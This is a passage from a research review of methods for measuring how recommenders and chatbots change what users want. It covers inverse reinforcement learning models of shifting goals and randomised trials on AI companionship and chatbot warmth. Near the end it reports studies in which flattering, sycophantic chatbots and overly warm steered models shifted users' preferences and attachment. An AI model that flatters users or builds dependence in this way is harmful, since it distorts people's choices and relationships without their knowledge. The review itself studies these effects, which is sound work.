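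The network's largest error for that system was in the score based on random-feed preferences. It estimated +1.48 when the true value was −1.83, so even the sign was wrong. It also got the sign of this score wrong for the unpenalised system trained on the simulated users. Its other estimates for the first system were closer: 6.49 for engagement, where the true value was 6.40, and −0.80 for the score based on initial preferences, where the true value was −1.24.

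Yet the network had forecast the population's drift under a random feed quite well. To compute the scores, the analyst must make a harder prediction about how a particular user's preferences would have changed under a random feed, having only seen her with a different one. Carroll and colleagues found that their networks were somewhat worse at this type of prediction in general.

They suggest that if a model predicts people's behaviour well, we can have some confidence in its estimates of preference change. The breakdown above is a reason for caution. Engagement is the part of the score closest to observable behaviour, and for one system the network estimated it almost perfectly but got the effect on preferences badly wrong.

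The training data were also more favourable than real logs, which come from systems that adapt to each user. The policies that generated the data ignored users' histories, so there was no algorithmic confounding. Half the sequences came from a policy that showed the full range of content 80% of the time, much like the random feed under which the network later had to predict preferences.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real people's preferences also change through their beliefs about the world, and capturing this might take far more data, and more varied data. The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender that plans ahead would gain from shifting preferences, which won't be true in every setting. The method also requires someone to specify a choice model. It treats whatever explains a person's choices at the moment as her preferences, which may differ from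 what she wants in the long run.

### What researchers have done with real logs

Many working recommenders already learn something about how people's tastes change. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a 2009 method by Koren that fits linear trends to users' ratings, along with neural networks that predict the next item from a person's recent history. These methods improve recommendations, but their designers had no need to separate changes the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway. Lankireddy and colleagues conclude that the effect of such systems on preferences remains unclear.

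*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) fits an explicit model of shifting preferences to real data, including a book dataset. When one reader's interest in children's books dropped sharply, the model's representation of that reader changed with it. This check compares the model with the categories people interacted with, so it shows that the model tracks behaviour. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, the work mainly addresses shifts with outside causes rather than shifts caused by recommendations.

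*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024), a study at YouTube Music, comes closer to simulating users under a new policy. The researchers trained models of users on records of how new users signed up and what they listened to afterwards, then let these simulated users interact with the company's production software. They wanted to find better ways of asking new users about their tastes, and did not study whether the recommendations later changed those tastes.

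Researchers have fitted models of changing preferences to real logs and have used real logs to simulate users. It is hard to find published work that does both to predict how a new policy would change what people want, which Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022. One practical obstacle is that their method needs a record of everything the app offered at each step, as well as what the person picked.

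### What chatbot logs have shown

Studies of conversation logs have mostly examined how people use chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most users in the study would be new to it.

In a separate sample of conversations, drawn at random each day from users who passed the same filter, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. But individual users' messages became only 6 to 10% more complex. The corresponding changes in the daily samples were about three times as large, and the differences between occasional and frequent users were about ten times as large. Newer users behaved differently from earlier ones, and people who later became heavy users were different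 from the start. An analyst who fitted preference dynamics to the population averages would have mistaken these differences between users for changes in individual users' preferences.

Stable habits don't imply stable preferences, though. Hicke and Tomlinson used a language model to sort conversations into broad types of task and subject, so someone who asked for a weekly news summary would be classified the same way throughout, even if she had come to prefer a different political slant.

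Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed the opening messages of 139,535 sessions from 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Phrasing settled within a handful of sessions, and wording that a user tried early on was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. Users began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

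That last result may not be the effect of a new policy, because users chose when to switch, and those who switched may have been in the mood to experiment. Zhu and colleagues say that their data can't support causal claims. Users can also change how they phrase requests without changing what they prefer in the answers.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer to measuring preferences by summarising each WildChat user's history as a written profile. Some profiles contained consistent wishes, such as repeated requests for analogies, and some users' needs appeared to evolve. Other users gave little feedback. Without a comparison policy, the profiles can't show whether the chatbot contributed to the apparent changes in users' needs.

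WildChat is also unreliable for tracking individuals. It identifies people only by a hashed IP address, so a family sharing a connection could look like one person with rapidly changing interests. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains many automated prompts and far more expert users than a typical sample would.

### Why conversations are harder to model

A feed chooses from a catalogue, so many users see the same clip, but a chatbot writes something new almost every time. Carroll and colleagues let their recommenders choose between only six kinds of feed, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different strings of ten words. To estimate the effect of a reply, an analyst has to group it with others, for instance by whether it agrees with the user or challenges her, and the estimate depends on the grouping. If flattery changes people and polite agreement doesn't, grouping both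 under "agrees" gives an average effect that is wrong for each of them, and also wrong for a new chatbot that flatters more than the one in the logs.

Conditional logit needs a full list of the options, which the analyst can't supply for a user's messages because the user can type anything. A viewer who skips a cooking clip has turned it down, but a chatbot user who never asks for shorter answers may like long ones or may not have thought to ask. Zhu and colleagues' results make the second explanation quite plausible, since people who could phrase their requests however they liked stuck to a few early habits.

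Most messages also set a task instead of expressing a choice. If a woman asks about mortgages in March and nurseries in June, her circumstances have probably changed, and her chatbot is unlikely to be the cause. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users chose from known options at every step for ten steps, but a real conversation may contain no comparable choice.

Developers could have a chatbot occasionally offer a menu, such as two replies to pick from or three films to ask about, and record what the user chooses. The choice model would work again because the options would be known. If the chatbot drew the options at random, the analyst could compare the same person's choices over several months. The records would cover only the subjects on which the chatbot offered a choice, and only the people who made one.

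## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover changing goals?

Most models that researchers fit to logs explain a choice by how much the person likes each option at that moment. But people also choose things for what they lead to, as when a student sits through a dull lecture to get a degree. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks at a whole sequence of behaviour and infers a reward function, the scores that the person seems to be pursuing. It assumes that the person plans ahead more or less well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. Most people can drive, but few could write down a reward function for driving well, so car makers can infer one from how their customers drive.

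### Choices as steps in a plan

Suppose an app offers a viewer a comedy clip or a dull tutorial. If she finishes the tutorial, she gets a concert film the next day, and otherwise she gets nothing that day. Comedy is worth 1 to her, the tutorial −1 and the concert film 3. She compares 1 for the comedy with −1 + 3 = 2 for the tutorial and the film, so under the logit rule she picks the tutorial 73% of the time. An analyst who looked only at that choice would conclude that she prefers tutorials to comedy.

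Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common version of the method, keeps the logit rule but replaces the immediate value of an action with its long-run value Q:

P(action) = exp(Q(action)) / Σ exp(Q(each available action))

Q(action) = reward now + δ · expected value of what follows

The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. It is 1 in the example.

Planning can make behaviour change even when tastes don't. If the viewer's subscription ends tonight, she will never see the concert, so she picks the tutorial only 12% of the time. Under a model of single choices, she would appear to have lost interest in tutorials, but a model that includes planning can fit both evenings with the same reward.

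### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The viewer would also pick the tutorial 73% of the time if the tutorial were worth 2 to her and the concert 0. Any two values that add up to 2 give the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an even simpler example, in which someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

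The difference matters when the app changes. If the app stopped offering the concert, a viewer who wanted the concert would pick the tutorial 12% of the time, while a viewer who liked tutorials would still pick it 73% of the time.

A common way to choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour is to pick the one that makes that behaviour most likely. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) illustrate this with a single path across a grid that reaches its goal without touching any puddles. Their method infers a dislike of puddles, because someone who didn't mind them would often have stepped in one. The inference is sensible, but the person may have picked the path by chance from many equally short routes.

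The problem gets far worse if the reward can be different at every step. Shehab and colleagues use a known formula for all the rewards that fit a given pattern of behaviour:

reward(s, a, t) = log P(a in s at time t) + v(s, t) − δ · average of v(next situation, t + 1)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and v is the value of being in a situation from then on. The analyst can set v to any numbers, as long as it is zero after the last step, and the resulting rewards will produce exactly the same behaviour.

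Setting v to zero everywhere makes each reward equal to the logarithm of the action's probability. The person then appears to care only about the present, as if the viewer liked tutorials and had no interest in the concert. With a separate reward at each step, this explanation fits any behaviour, so assuming that people plan no longer helps the analyst rule anything out.

Shehab and colleagues' test grid has 25 squares, five actions and 50 time steps. If the reward can differ at every step, there are 6,250 unknown numbers, and the formula leaves 1,250 of them free. A constant reward has only 125 numbers, which must fit the behaviour at all 50 steps, so it will not fit most behaviour that varies over time. Researchers therefore look for rewards that can change, but not arbitrarily.

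### A few rewards and the switches between them

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assume that each *trajectory*, a recorded sequence of situations and actions, has a single reward, but that rewards can differ between trajectories. For example, a driver may prioritize safety on a trip to the shops one day and speed on the way to a meeting the next. Their method sorts trajectories into clusters and fits a reward to each cluster. An analyst could treat each week of a user's history as one trajectory and see whether the user moves between clusters, but this would not separate changes within a week.

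Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, allow switches within a trajectory. The person has a small set of possible rewards, one of which is active at any moment. The analyst chooses how many there are, then estimates them as follows:

1. Guess the rewards and the chances of switching between them.
2. For each moment in each record, calculate the chance that each reward was active.
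3. Refit each reward to the choices, giving each choice a weight equal to the chance that this reward was active.
4. Refit the switching chances to the switches that step 2 implies.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimates settle.

Suppose a viewer has two goals, learning and unwinding. The current guess is that she picks a tutorial over a comedy 80% of the time when she wants to learn and 20% of the time when she wants to unwind. The two goals are equally likely on the first night, and she has a 90% chance of keeping the same goal from one night to the next. Over three nights, she picks a tutorial, then a comedy, then another tutorial.

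The comedy alone gives only a 20% chance that she wanted to learn that night. Step 2 raises this to 67% because her choices on the nights before and after suggest she wanted to learn, and goals tend to last. Step 3 then counts the comedy as two thirds of a choice when estimating the learning reward and one third of a choice when estimating the unwinding reward.

Each round makes the recorded behaviour at least as likely under the model as before, but the process can end at a poor solution. Nguyen and colleagues therefore run it from 20 random starting guesses and keep the best result.

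Nguyen and colleagues tried the method on 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same start and destination. It found one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for detouring along particular roads. When they allowed a third reward, two of the three were similar. Drivers with the direct goal rarely changed it, while drivers on a detour tended to keep that goal at low speed and abandon it at high speed. This pattern may partly reflect the taxi's location rather than its speed. In the trip they describe, the taxi was slow because it was climbing a slip road, and the driver's goal changed after the taxi turned onto flat ground.

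### Rewards that drift

Hunger and tiredness build up gradually, so Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let rewards drift. They describe an animal's reward with a few *goal maps*, each of which gives every place a score. The reward at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps, and each weight follows a random walk:

weight now = weight a moment ago + a small random change

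One study used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the changing goals of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and endpoints. For ten thirsty mice, the method found one reward map centred on the water port and another centred on home. The water port was more rewarding at first, but home overtook it after about six seconds. Ten other mice, which had not gone without water, had a map for exploring instead of one for water.

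Encouragingly, these results seem to fit what the researchers knew about which mice were thirsty. But the second group also had no access to the water port, so its behaviour could hardly have revealed a goal of drinking there. The method fits a single curve for each weight to about 160 similar trajectories, and it may need more than a hundred. To use it on an app, an analyst would have to assume that many users change in the same way at the same time. If each user changed suddenly but in a different week, the curve would probably show a gradual change that no user experienced.

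*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fitted a switching model to recordings from the same maze and also found plausible goals, which it labelled "thirsty" and "tired". So finding plausible goals with either type of model is weak evidence about whether the goals changed gradually or suddenly.

A company might prefer a running estimate to one made after the fact. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, analyse an estimator that tracks a reward as it jumps between values at random. The estimator gives new data the same influence however long it has been running, so it can follow late jumps. However, the observer needs to see how a learning algorithm adjusts its settings at each step, which reveals the direction in which reward increases. People's choices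 don't provide this information. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the same analysis with radar systems as the main application.

That book also covers Afriat's theorem, which gives a test for whether any unchanging set of preferences could explain a series of purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when B is cheaper, and later buys B when A is cheaper, no unchanging set of preferences can explain both purchases. Either her tastes changed or she wasn't choosing consistently. Passing the test doesn't show that her tastes stayed the same.

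### The fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues look for the smallest number of reward changes that could explain the behaviour. This kind of problem is usually hard to solve exactly, but they prove that theirs can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It repeatedly halves the range of possible starting points to find the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. It marks a switch at the start of that stretch, then repeats the search on the earlier part of the record. Checking each candidate stretch only requires solving a set of linear equations.

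Making every stretch as long as possible gives the fewest switches for two reasons. Any part of a stretch that one reward can explain can also be explained by that reward, so a longer stretch never leaves more work for later. And the values the algorithm picks for one stretch never rule out a constant reward for the stretch before it. (The printed proof of this second point adjusts the reward at only one step, which would stop it being constant. The argument works if v for each situation changes by the same amount at every step, including the end of the stretch. By the formula above, the reward then also changes equally at every step and stays constant.)

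The guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the exact chance of every action in every situation at every step. With real records these chances are estimates, so Shehab and colleagues allow a margin of error around each one. They tested this on ten simulated reward sequences with five switches each:

| Trajectories | Switches found (average) | Agreement with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
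| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

(Agreement is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing.)

The method needed so much data partly because some of these changes in reward were small. Still, eight million trajectories is a lot for a grid of 25 squares, and the agent's goals changed at the same moments in every one. When the method got the number of switches wrong, it always found too few. This is reasonable when the aim is to find the simplest explanation, but it means that a finding of no switches is weak evidence that an app doesn't change its users, unless the data are plentiful.

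### How gradual influence disappears

Suppose a feed raises the value a viewer places on a genre by 0.2 each week, from −1.4 in week 1 to 0.4 in week 10. Skipping is worth 0 and she doesn't plan ahead, so her chance of clicking rises from 20% to 60%. An analyst estimates the value each week and happens to be exactly right, but allows for an error of 0.5 in either direction.

Working backwards, the algorithm finds that a constant value of −0.1 fits weeks 5 to 10 and −1.1 fits weeks 1 to 4. It therefore reports one sudden change at the start of week 5. Somebody might then look for a cause in that week, although nothing happened. A change in week 6 or 7 would have fitted equally well, but the algorithm always picks the earliest one that fits.

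With a margin of 0.9, a constant value of −0.5 fits all ten weeks, so the algorithm finds no change, even though a simple chart of her weekly click rate would show a steady rise. The algorithm misses the rise because it treats each week's margin separately. Gradual influence would produce errors that are negative in the early weeks and positive in the later ones, but the algorithm penalizes these no more than errors in random order.

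Shehab and colleagues' other method suits gradual change better. It lets the reward change at every step but assumes all the rewards are mixtures of a few features, such as closeness to home and closeness to water. It also estimates the features, whereas Carroll, Dragan and colleagues take the features of content as given. If the rewards are the columns of a table, the number of features needed is the table's *rank*. Finding the lowest rank that fits the behaviour is hard in general, so the method minimises the nuclear norm, a related quantity for which efficient algorithms exist.

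In a simulation with two features, Shehab and colleagues' method recovered both. Ashwood and colleagues' method gave a noisier result, but it was too slow to run on as much data. Shehab and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could predict behaviour after they added barriers or sticky squares to the grid, which is roughly the problem a company faces when it is about to change its recommender. Their rewards predicted it better than those from Ashwood and colleagues' method or from a method with one fixed reward. For this test, they gave the methods the exact behaviour rather than a limited sample.

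The features are unique only up to mixing, meaning that combinations of them can fit equally well if the weights are adjusted to match. For example, "home" and "water" could be replaced by "home plus water" and "home minus water". Shehab and colleagues aligned their results with the true features before comparing them, which nobody can do with real users because their true features are unknown.

### Goals that respond to events

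In most of these models, goals change by chance or with time. Estimating induced shifts requires a model in which the probability of switching goals depends on what the system does. Nguyen and colleagues' model allows this in principle, because its switching probabilities can depend on observed features. Their opening example is a driver who stops using the motorway when a toll takes effect. Replacing the toll with the clip an app has just shown gives something close to the preference dynamics this report is about.

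Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, point out that a model in which the next goal depends only on the present one cannot capture goals triggered by circumstances. In their model, the next goal also depends on where the animal is. A mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water port will probably look for something else to do, while one that has been away for some time may be getting thirsty again.

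*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) lets the next goal depend on the whole history so far, from which a small neural network computes a probability for each goal. The rest of the estimation resembles the loop described above.

One test used simulated agents that try to reach a corner of a grid and run into barriers. Each barrier raises an agent's chance of giving up by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, and the barrier count resets when the agent switches goals. The network that estimated the agent's goal was not given this count, but its estimates changed with it. A model in which the next goal depends only on the current one, by comparison, predicted actions nearly as well but was worse at recovering the reward for giving up. An analyst who judges models only by how well they predict behaviour could therefore miss this kind of cumulative influence.

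On the mouse recordings, the network predicted behaviour better than Ke and colleagues' model. The network's inputs at each step included the action taken at that step, which may explain some of its advantage.

Replacing the barriers with an app's recommendations would give a model of how repeated exposure changes goals. Ke and colleagues tested their model on animals and simulations, and Sheng and colleagues added a robot arm controlled by people. The surroundings did not adapt to the individual in any of these tests. Because a recommender does adapt, the analyst would still need some random exposures to avoid algorithmic confounding.

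The planning assumption also causes problems on an app. These methods require a model of what follows each action, which depends on the walls in a maze and on the recommender in an app. If the company changes the recommender without telling a viewer, she will act for a while as if it still worked the old way. An analyst who assumes she already knows how the new one works may mistake her gradual adjustment for a change of goals.

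Scaling to large problems is another obstacle. Ashwood and colleagues learn a separate score for each place in each goal map, which is manageable for a maze but not for a large catalogue of videos. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends this type of analysis to continuous movement, but its method can calculate the rewards themselves only for a limited set of distinct situations.

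A switch between rewards in the model doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's values have changed. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) studies clinicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening condition, differently as it gets worse. Its method divides the records into stages and learns a way of treating patients in each. The clinicians presumably wanted the patient to survive at every stage. If the model's description of the situation included everything they knew about the patient, one constant reward might explain all the stages. Likewise, a mouse that heads for water when thirsty and for home when tired may have had the same preferences all night. Before treating a switch as evidence that an app had changed what a user wants, an analyst would need to record things like the time of day and the user's current task.

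## What have randomised experiments found?

Every method described so far needs data on exposures that the system did not choose based on what it knew about the user. Experiments provide this data by assigning feeds or chatbots at random. The groups stay comparable only if the same kinds of people drop out of each.

Most experiments compare the groups once, after minutes or weeks, so they measure an average effect at one moment. To predict a new policy's effects over a year, a company needs to know the preference dynamics, and many different dynamics can produce the same average effect.

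### From an average effect to dynamics

Suppose the video app in the running example randomly gives new users heavy or light exposure to a genre, and the analyst can measure exactly who has become keen. All the users start casual. After a week, the share who are keen is 0.15 with heavy exposure and 0.05 with light exposure. The gap of 0.10 is the difference between the two groups' values of a, the weekly chance of becoming keen.

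The gap can't be used to estimate b, the chance of losing interest, because nobody was keen at the start of the week. The gap will end up at 0.27 if b is 0.10 and at 0.09 if b is 0.90. If b is 0, the gap will eventually disappear, because everyone will become keen under either policy.

Measuring the groups every week helps because, if the two-state model is right, the shares of people who are keen in weeks 1 and 2 are enough to work out a and b. But people who became keen under heavy exposure might stay keen for longer than the model predicts once exposure drops. The app has to randomise again to find out whether they do.

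Suppose a random half of the heavy group is switched to light exposure after eight weeks. Under the model, the gap between these users and those who had light exposure all along starts at 0.30 and shrinks by 15% a week, to 0.16 four weeks after the switch and 0.08 after eight. If the real gap shrinks more slowly, heavy exposure has had a lasting effect that the model leaves out.

Researchers can also keep the total exposure the same and randomise its order. If the order matters, people's responses depend on what they saw earlier.

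### The same comics in a different order

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind with paid online workers. Everyone in the comparison read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each one from 1 to 9. Forty people rotated through the series, while the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. The session took less than half an hour.

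If people's tastes had stayed fixed, each series should have received about the same average rating in both groups. The liberal political cartoons scored 0.57 points higher when the series alternated (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), the conservative cartoons 0.45 points higher, and a family comic 0.29 higher. The differences for the other two series, 0.13 and 0.05, were too small to distinguish from zero.

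People who read comics every day rated all five series higher when they read them in blocks, while less frequent readers rated all five higher in rotation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the less frequent readers may have wanted variety or may have tired of a series at a different rate.

Chance could also explain this result. Each subgroup contained only 16 to 23 people, and some people rate everything generously. If one subgroup happened to get a few more of these generous raters, its ratings would be higher for all five series, which is what the researchers found. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling ratings instead of people, so the intervals probably understate this chance variation. Reading in blocks also puts one whole series at the start of the session and another at the end, when people may be tired of comics in general.

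The study is therefore suggestive evidence that enjoyment can change within half an hour. To estimate how boredom builds up and wears off, researchers would need to test more sequences, varying how many other comics appear between two from the same series. The software that Liu and colleagues built lets researchers set such sequences in advance.

### Choosing a partner and then getting one at random

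People who like talking to chatbots talk to them more, so conversation logs can't show whether the conversations caused that preference. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* describes two experiments that avoid this problem. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a partner, told them whether it was an AI or a human, and gave them five minutes to talk by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

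This design produces four groups, because people who wanted either partner could get either one. An ordinary log would mostly contain people who got the partner they wanted. The experiments also allow two comparisons that a log does not:

- **Same first choice, different partners.** The difference shows the influence of the conversation.
- **Same partner, different first choices.** The difference shows how people who select an AI differ from people who don't.

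People rated the AI as more empathetic and enjoyable than a human partner only if they had chosen to talk to an AI. When a language model scored the transcripts, the AI's empathy scores were the same for people who had wanted a human as for those who had chosen an AI, so the difference in people's ratings seems to come from how they experienced the conversation.

The conversation itself also influenced people's preferences. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This difference appeared whichever partner people had first chosen, so self-selection can't explain it.

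It's tempting to read this gap of 25 points as the pull of the AI. But the published group sizes show what the same people had chosen beforehand:

| | Talked to an AI | Talked to a human |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 529 | 415 |
| Chose an AI before the conversation | 67.7% | 62.2% |
| Chose an AI for next time | 70.1% | 45.5% |

The share choosing an AI rose by about 2 percentage points after a conversation with an AI and fell by about 17 points after a conversation with a human. This before-and-after comparison is less rigorous than the randomised one because the later question was about a future experience, not the one people had just recalled. Still, most of the gap between the two groups seems to come from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger after having done so.

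Participants' ratings suggest a reason for this, because they found the human partners much less judgemental than they had expected and the AI about one point more supportive. They were presumably learning what each partner was like, and someone who learns that strangers are kinder than she thought may choose differently even if she still wants the same things from a conversation.

The random assignment had some flaws. The software switched people to the AI if no human partner turned up within three minutes. In the first experiment, an error sent a batch of 50 people to the AI, and the researchers then dropped most of them at random. They also excluded more people from the human groups, often because of technical trouble or a partner who left. This may be why the two columns start at different levels, but it is unlikely to account for the final 25-point gap.

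### A month of daily conversations

The same researchers worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

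Among the 981 people analysed, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Everybody used ChatGPT, so these overall changes have no comparison group and might have happened anyway. The comparison between topics is more informative:

| Topic | Would choose an AI, start | Would choose an AI, end | Change in share choosing a human |
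|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | −10.3 points |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | −5.4 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.5 points |

Talking to a chatbot about non-personal topics for a month barely changed whom people would turn to about personal matters. An estimate of how "using a chatbot" changes preferences would therefore depend heavily on what participants talked about.

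The starting shares are a reason for caution because they differ by 11 points between the personal and non-personal groups, more than random assignment would usually produce with a few hundred people in each. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The researchers adjusted for starting preferences and still found that the odds of choosing an AI were about three times as high after personal topics as after non-personal ones, but this adjustment can't correct for unmeasured differences between the groups.

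The trial shows a shift after a month of regular use. The final survey came at the end of that month, so the trial can't show whether the shift would have lasted once people stopped.

People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. But validation was not randomised, and people who were already warming to the AI may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation. To find out whether a chatbot's manner changes people's preferences, researchers have to assign that manner at random.

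### Liking and wanting

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with unusual precision in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it writes, to push its style in a chosen direction. Multiplying the list by a larger number strengthens the push, and multiplying it by a negative number reverses the direction. Kirk and colleagues used one to make five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, with multipliers from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very eager to form a relationship). The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and took an interest in the user as a friend might.

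In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and surveyed them a month later. Both trials also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

Ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5, and fell at +1. Attachment followed a similar curve. An experiment that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the version with the largest effect. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about +0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme.

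In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones. A company that tested both for one session would have overestimated the longer-term advantage of the warm versions nearly threefold.

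Other measures moved differently. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones:

| Measure (0 to 100) | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
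| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues argue that this began to happen with the warm versions, since people found them less engaging as the weeks went by but grew sadder when conversations ended. If they are right, a method that infers a single preference from choices would not distinguish the two, because a person might keep returning to a chatbot she enjoys less and less.

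The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot and some sadness was natural. Sadness rose faster with warm versions, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of steering, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a behavioural test at the end of the study, in which people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and about 44% did. People said goodbye most often to moderately warm versions, but many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so warm and cold versions did not clearly differ overall. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

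They then sorted individuals by the direction of their trends. Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of people. That is less than the roughly 28% we would expect if the two were unrelated, given that wanting rose for 68% of people overall and liking fell for 41%. In most people, liking and wanting still moved together. The randomised comparison is better evidence of a problem, because for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed rising wanting and falling liking.

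The question about future companionship comes closest to measuring an induced shift, because it was about AI companions in general, not only the one people had used. After a month of use, the warm versions had raised people's intention to seek AI companionship. In the single-conversation trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Repetition may produce the shift, but the trials can't separate the number of conversations from the time since the last one. People in the main trial answered after weeks of recent conversations, while those in the other trial answered a month after their only one.

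The trial also found little effect on several outcomes that people worry or hope about. Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health. The confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), so any average effect over the month was probably tiny. The results for loneliness and social connection were similar. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Giving the model a memory mostly had no effect, although people noticed it.

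### Priorities that shift for one task

Some trials have tested whether an effect lasts after the conversation ends. *Deflecting the Value Compass* gave 200 people a series of other people's dilemmas, each setting personal interests against obligations to others. Of these participants, 150 discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

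The temporary shift towards personal concerns came mostly from higher ratings of *self-enhancement*, which covers values such as achievement and power. The shift was about the same for all three chatbots. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their ratings changed, so asking users whether they found an AI persuasive or trustworthy would have been a poor way to detect its influence.

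By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 scale points. About 0.1 points of that narrowing came from a rise in the control group's scores. With only 50 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a small lasting shift. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the original shift may be partly due to extra time spent thinking.

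In the study of moral judgements described at the start of this report, the effects had instead grown after two weeks. Its chatbots had instructions to change people's minds, and a neutral chat produced no change. That difference in purpose may explain why one effect lasted and the other faded, but the studies also measured different things. People can remember and repeat a moral verdict, while their value priorities depend more on the situation they are thinking about.

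### Flattery and memory

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that affirm whatever the user thinks. In the main trial, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had no AI conversations.

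People usually said they would rather take personal advice from close friends and family than from the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted throughout the three weeks.

This result could occur without any change in people's preferences. Each week, the survey asked people about the chatbot they were using, so the two groups were rating different products. Someone who has always liked agreeable advisers will be more inclined to consult an agreeable chatbot. If people had simply noticed which kind they had, we would expect a difference to appear early and persist.

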